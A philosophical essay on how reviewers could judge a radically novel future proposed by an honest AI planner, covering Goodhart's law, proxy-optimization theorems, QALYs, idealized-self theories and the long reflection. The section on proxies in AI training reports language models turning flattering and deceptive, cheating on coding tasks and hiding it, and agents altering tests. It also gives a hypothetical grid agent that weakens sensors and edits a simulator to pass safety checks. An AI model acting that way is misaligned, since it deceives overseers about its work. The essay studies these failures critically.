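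Philosophers who write about moral progress look for ways to recognize it. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* distinguishes changes in who people think matters, in what they think is good or bad, and in which values they put first. People looking back usually count it as progress when more beings come to matter. But Danaher warns that this trend may not continue, and some people firmly reject extending moral concern to artificial beings.

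The causes of a change can make it look less like progress. Danaher thinks it is probably no coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, when machines had reduced the demand for slave labour. Alexander suggests that wealth makes chastity and hard work less necessary and compassion more convenient. These explanations don't show that abolition was wrong, but they do suggest that people may adopt new values because circumstances have made them easier to hold. A planner that controls the circumstances could make many values easier to hold.

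A theory of progress is even less help in judging the forty-year plan, which mainly changes people's priorities. Residents value closeness more than privacy, and a theory that measures progress by people's concern for a wider range of others can't settle whether they should.

Danaher proposes studying systematically how values might change, which he calls axiological futurism. He complains that forecasters often expect dramatic new technology but nearly static values. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that our descendants would come to hold strange values even without AI. Danaher wants to map the possibilities using history, comparisons between cultures and experiments, and he does not claim to predict which will come about. An honest planner could contribute by reporting which values residents of the planned future would gain, lose or reorder. Reviewers could then work out what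 it would be like to hold those values, as a historian does with the beliefs behind an abandoned scientific theory. That might clear up some misunderstandings, but reviewers could fully understand the values without being tempted to adopt them, just as a historian can understand phlogiston without being tempted to believe in it.

### Videos from a far future

The LessWrong post *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, by kh, describes a harder version of the merchant's first visit. Someone watches videos of two distant futures. In one, alien AIs have replaced everything remotely human. In the other, humanity has spent a million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. Both may look incomprehensible and empty, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer the second.

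kh expects a careful viewer to recognize some things in the human future, such as teaching, friendship and the pursuit of knowledge, in wildly altered forms. But most of its value would be invisible at first, because people reached it through a long series of decisions. To judge it, the viewer might have to work through those decisions in order, hear the arguments that people heard, become clever enough to follow them, and perhaps try some of the experiences. The merchant's ten years of study were a small example. He could make sense of a secular state by starting with the wars of religion, which he already knew about.

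Even a million years of study might not produce agreement. kh thinks a viewer who reflected alone would probably still find the other world rather empty, just as someone who became a mathematician might have thought a composer's life much worse, and a composer might have thought the same of a mathematician's. kh also doesn't want the viewer to defer to the inhabitants, because a series of reasonable-looking steps can still go badly wrong. kh favours the human future because people's own developing judgement would guide it, and kh trusts that judgement to get more right than the alternatives would. The videos will not reassure a reviewer who doubts this.

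This is awkward for the forty-year plan in particular. kh wants people to shape the future from inside human life, and opposes building a separate, more capable system to design it for them. If a planner has chosen the steps in advance, the reasons behind them may be the planner's and not the residents'. A reviewer should therefore ask for the history of the plan as well as a picture of its result. She can ask who would object at each step, what the others would say to them, and whether she could accept the answer from where she stands now. (The reversal test, which asks whether someone who opposes a change would also oppose its opposite, can help her find out whether she is merely attached to what she has.)

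Suppose she objects to the loss of private memory. The planner might forecast that residents will open their memories in year twelve because children had been suffering abuse that no one else could see, and that they will argue for two years about whether protecting the children is worth the loss of privacy. She knows about such abuse and can weigh that argument today, even if she would have voted with the losing side. Or the planner might forecast no argument, because a treatment introduced in year nine for another purpose will have stopped people from minding the loss. In that case, she has good reason to trust her objection.

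## Falling back on indicators that can be measured

A reviewer who trusts neither her own reaction to the forty-year plan nor the approval of its future residents may ask for figures such as average lifespan, income and reported happiness. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Asking for them is sensible, because when fewer of a country's children die and its people have more to spend, life there has usually improved.

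The figures become a less reliable guide to good outcomes once the planner uses them to choose between plans. Suppose the reviewers ask for the plan with the longest average lifespan, and the planner searches through a billion. Many plans will include clean water and new medicines. To come first, a plan must also add a few more months, perhaps by banning mountaineering and putting a medical monitor in every bedroom. Long lives used to be a sign of good lives because the same things, such as food and safety, produced both. A planner that searches hard enough will find ways to lengthen lives without making them better. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

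An honest planner won't falsify the figures and will disclose the bedroom monitors if asked. But the reviewers turned to indicators because they could not judge the whole outcome, so even with a full description, they may not know what to count against a high score.

### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) made this worry central to debates about AI, though he wrote that none of his concerns were new. He contrasted persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether electing her would bring about the society he wants. Someone can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and repeating whatever works. Trial and error won't work for helping him decide, which requires understanding why the help will lead to a good result. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier, because it can test a huge number of strategies against a measurable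 goal.

Christiano expects proxies to work at first and then fail. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safer may eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the system grows more complex, they have to hand this work to AI too, which again needs a measurable goal. Christiano doubts that there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer for a while.

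Commenting on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organizations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but thought it was the most likely way for things to go wrong with current methods, which mostly involve trying things and doing more of what works. Rohin Shah expected the problem to be solved by default, because AI could also improve human reasoning. Carl Shulman thought that people with fairly well-aligned systems would quickly use them to build better ones and undo the damage.

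These objections apply to some extent to the honest planner. It could pursue a goal that nobody can measure if the reviewers could tell it which goal, and it could help them reason. But better reasoning may not give a reviewer a preference about shared memory if she has none.

People also often notice quickly when a target has gone wrong. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a standard method of optimization, once used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could reject these solutions because he knew what people can eat. If households of three hundred are a similar mistake in the forty-year plan, reviewers have no comparable knowledge that would help them notice it.

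### Ten units of health and self-government

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the mechanism mathematically. A state of the world *s* is a set of levels for L attributes that people value, such as health, friendship and self-government. True utility U(*s*) and cost C(*s*) both rise with each attribute. Because resources are limited, only states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. An AI system maximizes a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.

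Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If the proxy ignored friendship and some friendship remained, the system could raise its score by taking away a little of it and using the resources for health, so that state would not be final.

Suppose a planner must divide a society's ten units of resources between health *h* and self-government *g*, but can see only *h*. The true value of a division is √*h* + √*g*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before.

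| Health (the indicator) | Self-government | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If a society starts with two units of health, it benefits at first from a planner that maximizes health. True value peaks at 4.47, when the split between health and self-government is even. After that, the health indicator doubles from 5 to 10 while true value falls to 3.16. Nearly two-thirds of this loss comes with the last unit, when self-government disappears.

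Self-government cannot fall below zero here, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that the set of possible states with at least a given utility is always *compact*. Roughly, this means that continuing to change the world in one direction will eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or has less than that utility. They prove that maximizing any incomplete proxy will then push true utility below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

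The model takes the list of valued attributes as fixed, but the forty-year plan might create new ones. Nobody yet has the closeness that comes from sharing memories, so that attribute is already at its lowest level. Even if it turned out to be very valuable, a planner that maximized lifespan would have no reason to produce it. Maximizing indicators chosen today can therefore prevent new goods from arising as well as destroy existing ones.

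### When following a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but finds the second an unconvincing explanation of why proxies fail, because it shows only that great harm would follow if some neglected attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps none can fall that far. Compactness also rules out the view that there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under that view too.

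Neth proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some attribute that the proxy ignores, and every possible world with only the minimum of that attribute is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. A society that divides its ten units evenly between health and self-government meets the condition, because without self-government it can reach a true value of at most 3.16. But a badly run society with only two units of each has a true value of 2.83, so it would gain from maximizing health alone, even if it lost all its self-government.

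This example supports the usual defence of proxies, that they are often the best guide available. Neth grants that following a proxy can be better than doing nothing, and compares the loss it causes with what it would take to find out what people really value. In the example, maximizing health loses 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 units of value, so a society should be willing to give up as much as that to discover and pursue the true formula instead. For the forty-year plan, though, nobody knows how to discover the true formula.

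The defence has also come up in the debate over Christiano's scenario. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) gave the example of American police departments that keep using racially biased prediction software because it helps them meet their targets cheaply. Shah replied that if the software reduced crime at lower cost, it was not obvious that people would, on reflection, prefer the human bias it replaced. Clarke conceded the point but worried that such systems would become entrenched and do more harm once they were more capable. Similarly, a reviewer can have good reason to compare two hospitals by lifespan but still refuse to use it to decide how everyone will live.

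### Proxies in AI training

Developers train AI systems on proxies, such as users' ratings or the number of tests a program passes, and the systems often find ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Neth cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models became flattering and deceptive because users liked it, and another from 2025 in which models cheated on coding problems and hid it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests instead of fixing the program. People can recognize such cheating because they know what a working program is.

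Marklund and colleagues imagine a more dangerous case in which a highly capable agent manages the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The results on both measures are now excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has grown.

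If a very capable agent's goal is fixed and scores only outcomes, making that goal safe can provably take an impractical amount of information. Any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer must in effect supply a long list of alternatives, which for a coding agent might run to millions or billions. An agent that acts at random needs no such list, because it is not competent enough to do much damage. Compared with such a list, three indicators give the planner very little information about what reviewers want.

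The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at least of others outside the same cluster. This is unrealistic for power cuts, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. It may be more realistic for radically novel outcomes, because a reviewer who has decided whether shared memory is desirable may still not know whether a life without sleep is.

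### Wanting the number itself

The discussion so far has assumed that people's values stay the same while the proxy rises. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a metric can change those values. A relative of Nguyen's took a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important than the opera or dinner.

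Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and the simplified versions come to dominate her reasoning. Numbers have an advantage because they are clear, both in her own thinking and when she has to justify it to others. Reviewers would feel this pressure strongly because they must defend their decision in public. Nguyen excludes people who choose a metric for themselves, monitor it and adjust it to fit their fuller values. Metrics captured him too for a time, according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a programme about his 2026 book. After ten years in philosophy he was so bored with his writing that he nearly quit, and he recovered by ignoring the metrics and following his curiosity.

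These stories show that value capture happens, though not how often. If it happened to the society with ten units, its members might come to value health alone, so that √*h* described everything they cared about. As health rose from 5 to 10, value by their new standard would rise from 2.24 to 3.16, while by the old standard it fell from 4.47 to 3.16. A planner could truthfully forecast that they would be pleased with every step. (Whether reviewers should defer to contented people of the future is a separate question.)

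### The quality-adjusted life year

The *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is one of the most careful attempts to measure how good a life is. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses it to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, and a year in a state that people consider as bad as being dead counts as zero.

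Suppose that a patient would live for 6 years at a quality of 0.5 without a treatment, and for 8 years at 0.7 with it. The treatment gains

(8 × 0.7) − (6 × 0.5) = 5.6 − 3.0 = 2.6 QALYs.

If it costs £52,000, each QALY costs £20,000, and NICE can compare this figure with those for other treatments.

The quality figures come from the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire in which patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains that each area has five levels, from "no problems" to "extreme problems", which makes 3,125 possible combinations. A mathematical model called a *value set* turns each combination into a single number.

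The numbers come from the judgements of the general public, most of whom have never been in the states they judge. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed a representative sample of British adults about 102 of the combinations, using a method called *time trade-off*. In its basic form, someone who finds 10 years in a given state exactly as good as 7 years in full health gives that state a value of 0.7. The model estimates the values of the remaining combinations.

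Using the public's judgement this way is contentious even for ordinary illness. As with dialysis, the public may rate some conditions as worse than they are to live with, and patients may have forgotten what they lost. But everyone knows something about pain, and interviewers can ask both groups how bad a condition is.

Suppose that a forty-year-old reviewer would live to eight hundred under the forty-year plan, with no problems in any of the five areas. The plan would give her 760 QALYs. If she could otherwise expect 45 more years at a quality of 0.9, her present life would give her 40.5. The version of the plan in which nobody may leave their household could also score 760. The questionnaire would detect misery, but it doesn't ask whether people are free to leave, and its question about usual activities would miss the restriction because leaving would not be a usual activity there.

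Researchers could add a question about shared memory, but they would then need to assign a value to each possible answer. An interviewer might ask people how many years of ordinary life would be as good as 10 years in a household of three hundred, but their estimates could be as arbitrary as the prices people put on the unpleasant sound. The method also treats every year in a given state as equally valuable, and nobody knows whether a person's six-hundredth year would be worth as much as her sixtieth.

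### What could keep indicators useful

Adding indicators to the forty-year plan would expose some losses but miss those that reviewers cannot imagine, because indicators can cover only what someone has thought to measure. If the planner also had to report self-government, or some measure of how much power people keep, reviewers would notice if it fell to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would still apply, because it covers any proxy that leaves something out, however many attributes the proxy includes. They model a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the system maximized, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

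Limiting how far a planner pursues an indicator works better than maximizing it. In the table, a planner that stops once health reaches 8 produces a true value of 4.24, even though it has no information about self-government. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result, called *Goldilocks' law*. Under mild conditions, a proxy based on even a little information about what people want can improve on uninformed action, as long as the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Developers apply the same idea when they stop training early or keep a new model close to an earlier one.

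Limits also remain useful in unfamiliar worlds if they concern things that still matter there, such as how many children die young. But like davidad's floor, they can't be used to rank the plans that respect them. The stricter rule of leaving every unmeasured attribute unchanged would prevent the losses in the model, but it would also rule out the forty-year plan, which changes nearly everything.

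Periodic revision has worked fairly well for the QALY. NICE's previous value set used preferences from the 1990s, and NICE argued that people's views of what matters about their health had probably changed since. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* describes a value set as a snapshot of what a population cares about in a particular period. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports that the new values had a substantial and uneven effect when researchers reran 39 of NICE's decisions from 2016 to 2024. The questionnaire had also changed, from three levels to five, so new preferences may explain only part of the effect. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values.

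Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can also work in their model, if people keep switching the proxy to whatever matters most at the time and the system does not change the world faster than they can react. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, which would make proxies unnecessary. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. Even then, people have to notice the decline. Harm may take years to appear or may have another cause, and people who have come to value the metric itself may see only progress. Reviewers of the forty-year plan might not be able to tell in year fifteen whether life had become better or worse, and by then they would have grown used to the changes.

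Reviewers could also withhold some indicators from the planner's search and use them only to check the plans it proposes. Suppose they ask for long lives and low rates of disease, then check how many people would have a friend outside their household. Because the planner did not select plans for that figure, it is more likely to reveal a loss that the other figures don't show. The check works best the first time, because reviewers who keep rejecting plans until one has enough of these friendships are selecting for that figure too.

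## What a better-informed version of the reviewer would want

Indicators can't measure a loss nobody has thought of. A reviewer who knew more might think of it, and a planner with reliable forecasts could predict what she would say. This suggests another standard, that an outcome is desirable for a person if an idealized version of her would endorse it. The *idealized self* is the reviewer as she would be with better information, reasoning or powers of reflection. She can judge the forty-year plan without having grown up under it, so her approval seems more trustworthy than that of its contented residents.

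People already reason this way about small matters. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot built by aliens, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew that, he would stop caring about its happiness. In another example, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that donating that money to a malaria charity would save several lives on average, and he would donate it if he pictured those lives more vividly.

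Alfred is wrong about a fact. Denny has his facts right, so we can call his choice a mistake only if we give more authority to the preference he would form after imagining the outcomes vividly than to the one he has now. A vivid description of the piano might have pushed him the other way. A reviewer of the forty-year plan already has accurate forecasts, so idealizing her would have to help her as it helps Denny, through more vivid imagining. Carlsmith suspects that too much of idealization's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's.

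### What different theories idealize

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to nineteenth-century philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick, who linked what is good for a person to what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. An honest planner supplies the intellectual part of that forecast, but if Paul is right about transformative experience, nobody can give the reviewer the emotional part in advance.

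A fully informed person may also want things that would be no use to her uninformed counterpart. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a version of her who knew everything would not want to. Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this problem by treating the idealized self as an advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a passage in which Railton imagines turning a person, A, into A+ by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. The filmgoer's idealized self would tell her to check the times. Philosophers call such theories *ideal-advisor theories*.

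Railton's advisor knows and imagines more than the actual person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more ambitious idealization that also changes people's characters and applies to humanity as a whole. In his proposal, a superintelligent AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

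Knowing more would help Fred if he asked for box A because he thought it contained a diamond, when the diamond was in box B. Thinking faster would let people find better ways to get what they want. The third condition applies when Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The system would not count the murder among the things Fred really wants. The last condition is needed because people change one another's minds, so the system shouldn't predict what each person would conclude in isolation.

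The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and would consider how strong and clear they are. A firm preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Where the system could not predict what people would come to want, it would leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced system with a complicated goal. We have assumed an honest planner, which removes part of that difficulty, but we still have to decide what to ask the planner for.

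Yudkowsky measured an idealized self's *distance* by how hard it would be to explain her wishes to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, a wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she could not understand it. He would let very distant selves warn people but would seldom let them give instructions. If such selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

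A reviewer who followed this rule would ignore a recommendation of the forty-year plan that they couldn't understand, but would act on a warning against it that they couldn't understand. This is sensible if refusing is safe. But people who refuse the plan will go on dying of old age, so a distant self might equally warn against refusing.

### Evidence of what is good, or what makes it good

The standard can mean that the better-informed self's endorsement *makes* an outcome good for the person, or that it is *evidence* that the outcome is good, as a doctor's opinion is evidence that a patient is ill.

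According to Sobel, David Enoch argues that the first reading leaves no good reason to idealize. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first. And if we correct them because corrected desires are a better guide to what is good for her, we seem to think something else makes things good.

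Sobel, once a leading critic of these theories, replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win, because their aim is to show her accurately what each one is like. Idealization has the same aim. A person who wants something only because she misunderstands it does not, in a sense, want it.

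This reply answers Enoch well for ice cream, because tasting a spoonful of liquorice barely changes the taster, but it works less well for an option that would change her. It also assumes that someone accurately acquainted with the options would form a preference, and that different accurate ways of acquainting her with them would produce the same one.

Idealization has to meet a lower standard if it is only a source of evidence. A definition of what is good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas evidence only has to be better than what she could get otherwise. crazy88 and a co-author defend coherent extrapolated volition on these grounds, as a way for an AI system to find out with reasonable accuracy what people value. The verdict of a reviewer's idealized self may reveal a preference about shared memory that she has but cannot yet work out. But if she has no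 settled preference, the verdict may only show how the procedure changed her.

### One judge for many lives

To compare the forty-year plan with the present, a fully informed advisor would need to know what both lives are like. In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that one person could know this, arguing that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one can prevent a person from experiencing another as she otherwise would. Sobel's later article gives the example of someone who wants to compare all her possible first kisses. She could not do it by trying them in turn, because after the first she would already have kissed someone.

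The most promising remedy is amnesia, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and remembers them all at the end. In crazy88 and a co-author's summary, Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike having lived it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might be a poor judge of ordinary life. She might think the actual person is so limited that he would be better off dead, much as people now might think they would be better off dead if an accident badly damaged their minds.

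The forty-year plan raises a further problem, because an advisor who remembers dozens of lives from the inside is already much like a resident of one of the plan's households. If she approves of shared memory, the amnesia procedure may have converted her to it. The lobotomy objection therefore applies to some idealized selves as well as to residents.

Connie Rosati has argued that no advisor could fill this role, even in principle. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, so normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate it. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

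Rosati also thinks the actual person might reasonably ignore such an advisor. Suppose someone upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how they feel, but she may lack it herself. The advisor's wishes may then mean no more to her than an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate.

Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown that an ideal advisor is impossible, only that imagining one leads to vexing problems. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments concern an advisor who knows everything about the options, and might not apply to one who knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. That restriction is sensible for most choices, but for the forty-year plan it may exclude what the reviewer wanted help with, if she can't remember a stranger's childhood and still be herself.

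Another reply uses many judges instead of one. In the *parliamentary model*, which crazy88 and a co-author adapt from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI system simulates many versions of a person who have developed in different ways, and some of them vote and trade in a parliament. Nobody needs amnesia, because no member has to experience every life, but this also means that no member can compare all the lives, and each may misjudge the ones she hasn't led. Someone must also choose the members, and if most of the possible versions were insane, choosing at random would produce an insane majority. The parliament's decision on the forty-year plan could depend on how many members had grown up in large households.

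### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks even the phrase "full information" makes an idealized self sound less strange than it would be. No human brain could hold that much information, so he pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe".

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. In it, patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says this something is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the point of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

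If Carlsmith went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with galaxy Joe. But his agreement wouldn't show that the process had given him insight, because a blow to the head can also change what a person agrees with. Carlsmith has to decide whether the process leads to insight or merely replaces him with someone else, and he considers three ways to choose a process he could trust.

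The reviewer could look for a way of idealizing his judgement that is best regardless of what he thinks of it. The most natural candidate is to give him all the facts. But the order in which he learns them may affect what he ends up wanting, and facts alone don't resolve conflicts between things he values. He would also have to choose how much weight to give simple principles relative to his intuitions about particular cases. Even requiring him to think calmly rather than passionately involves a judgement about which of his moods to trust.

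The reviewer could instead choose the process he already favours. But people are often as undecided about how to reflect as about what to value, and asking them to settle it by their favourite method is like asking a divided group to choose a voting rule using the best voting rule. This approach also puts the reviewer's views about reflection beyond criticism. Some people would choose a way of reflecting that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned much, and Carlsmith would like to be able to tell them that they were making a mistake.

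The remaining approach is to use the process that the reviewer's idealized self would choose, but this is circular, since he needs a process to find out who his idealized self is. He could instead accept any process that the resulting person approves of, but far too many processes would pass this test. Anyone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him grateful for the brainwashing.

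Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over the actual person, but he still finds such selves useful as advisers. He most trusts a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but is not much cleverer than he is. Paul Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, likewise called idealization a useful heuristic that doesn't work as a definition. He thinks it helps most when people are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to work out what is good. They can then often trust a version of themselves without those troubles to make better decisions, including about how to reflect further. He suggests moving in small steps, with each version of the person endorsing the next. The hard questions about values remain after a few steps have dealt with the obvious problems.

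This gives a reviewer reason to prefer modest idealizations of herself to ones as extreme as galaxy Joe. She could ask the planner what she would think after six months of study without a deadline, and which arguments would have changed her mind. She could then examine those arguments herself, whereas Carlsmith cannot examine galaxy Joe's. The planner may answer that she would still be undecided.

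### Reflecting together for centuries

The *long reflection*, an idea of the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, is a real process that would do for humanity what idealization does for one person. People would first make the world safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. They would then spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future is best before taking any irreversible step. Ord expects moral philosophy to be central but wants other disciplines to contribute. Many people would take only a passing interest, and ordinary life would go on.

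The reviewers could postpone the forty-year plan until the long reflection was over. But Robin Hanson objects that ordinary choices add up to irreversible change within a few decades, even when nobody intends it. Something like a world government would have to restrain an enormous range of activity to keep the world's options open for centuries. Whoever ran that government would gain great power, and could keep it by declaring the reflection unfinished.

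It would also be hard to tell honest agreement from conformity. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until it came under heavy pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If everyone approved of households of three hundred after two centuries of debate, excellent arguments might have persuaded them, or they might have inherited the view from grandparents who were pressured into it.

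An honest planner could avoid some of these problems by forecasting what a long reflection would conclude, without anyone having to hold one. The reviewers would then have to specify the reflection's rules and choose again among Carlsmith's three options, this time on behalf of everyone.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

The choice of procedure would matter much less if every reasonable one reached the same conclusion. They might, because many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences, and good forecasts could settle their disagreement. People with very different outlooks also agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy.

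Forethought's essay argues that this agreement will not last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, but once everyone has plenty of both, moral views will diverge at the extremes, as Scott Alexander also expects. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters may then want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which offers little to someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. If two walkers instead each take *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Good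 arguments might do that for people's moral views, so the comparison illustrates what would happen without convergence more than it shows that views won't converge.

Forethought therefore asks what could make people's moral views converge. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, reflection might lead people to them, but the truth might seem so alien that they wouldn't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways should reach exactly the same view. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would need to agree on which experiences are best, including some that nobody has yet had.

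The historical evidence is weak. According to the World Values Survey, societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer. But Forethought points out that this may be due to a wave of liberal ideas that could easily have turned out differently, the needs of industrial and post-industrial economies, or pressure to get on with trading partners. None of these causes is reflection, and any of them may not continue.

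People might also reject their idealized selves' conclusions. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She suspects that after countless years of reflection she would no longer think it right to favour one person over everyone else, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Her idealized self could try to explain her reasons, but they might be as hard for her to understand as online privacy would be for a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

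If reflection doesn't converge, the idealized verdict on the forty-year plan depends on how somebody set up the forecast. Suppose the planner simulates 1,000 reflections for each of two reviewers. In half of them the reviewer starts by studying loneliness, and in the other half by studying surveillance. The first reviewer approves the plan in 480 of the 500 reflections in each half. The second approves it in 450 of the 500 that start with loneliness, but in only 60 of the 500 that start with surveillance.

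The first reviewer has learned something about herself, at least for these two starting points. The second has an overall approval rate of 51 per cent, but that figure depends on the planner's mix of starting points. If the planner had started 900 of her reflections with loneliness and 100 with surveillance, her rate would have been 82 per cent. Neither figure measures how much she would like the plan on reflection. She should ask what persuaded her in each set of reflections and make up her own mind.

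Idealized selves who disagree about the plan may still all reject a version of it. If both reviewers rejected the locked households in nearly all of their reflections, wherever they started, that would be a good reason to rule those households out. Carlsmith similarly says that his own idealized selves may want very different things, but that none of the plausible ones wants to spend everything on eating bricks.

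Forethought thinks compromise offers more hope than agreement. In its example, most people want a future that fits common-sense morality, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. For the forty-year plan, people who wanted shared memory could form households while others kept their private lives. But if all of a man's friends want to join, a compromise could protect his old life only by keeping enough people outside for him to live among, and some of them might prefer to join too.

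## Handing the judgement to future or simulated reviewers

To compromise over the forty-year plan, each person must still know what she wants from it. Someone who doesn't know could leave the decision to someone better able to make it, such as herself in a few years. Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a step-by-step procedure for guiding a powerful AI system.

### One day at a time

Under their procedure, a reviewer judges only the next 24 hours. Each action the planner is considering leads to a slightly different tomorrow, with a slightly different version of the reviewer in it. She asks about these possible selves and picks the one she would most trust with the next judgement. She will probably pick one who has eaten over one who has missed a meal, for example. The self she picks becomes her *delegate*, looks one day further ahead, and picks a delegate of her own. The reviewer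 makes only the first choice herself. The planner predicts the rest, then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

People will usually pick a near-future self because they trust someone so similar to them. But a reviewer may pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she may even pick a machine.

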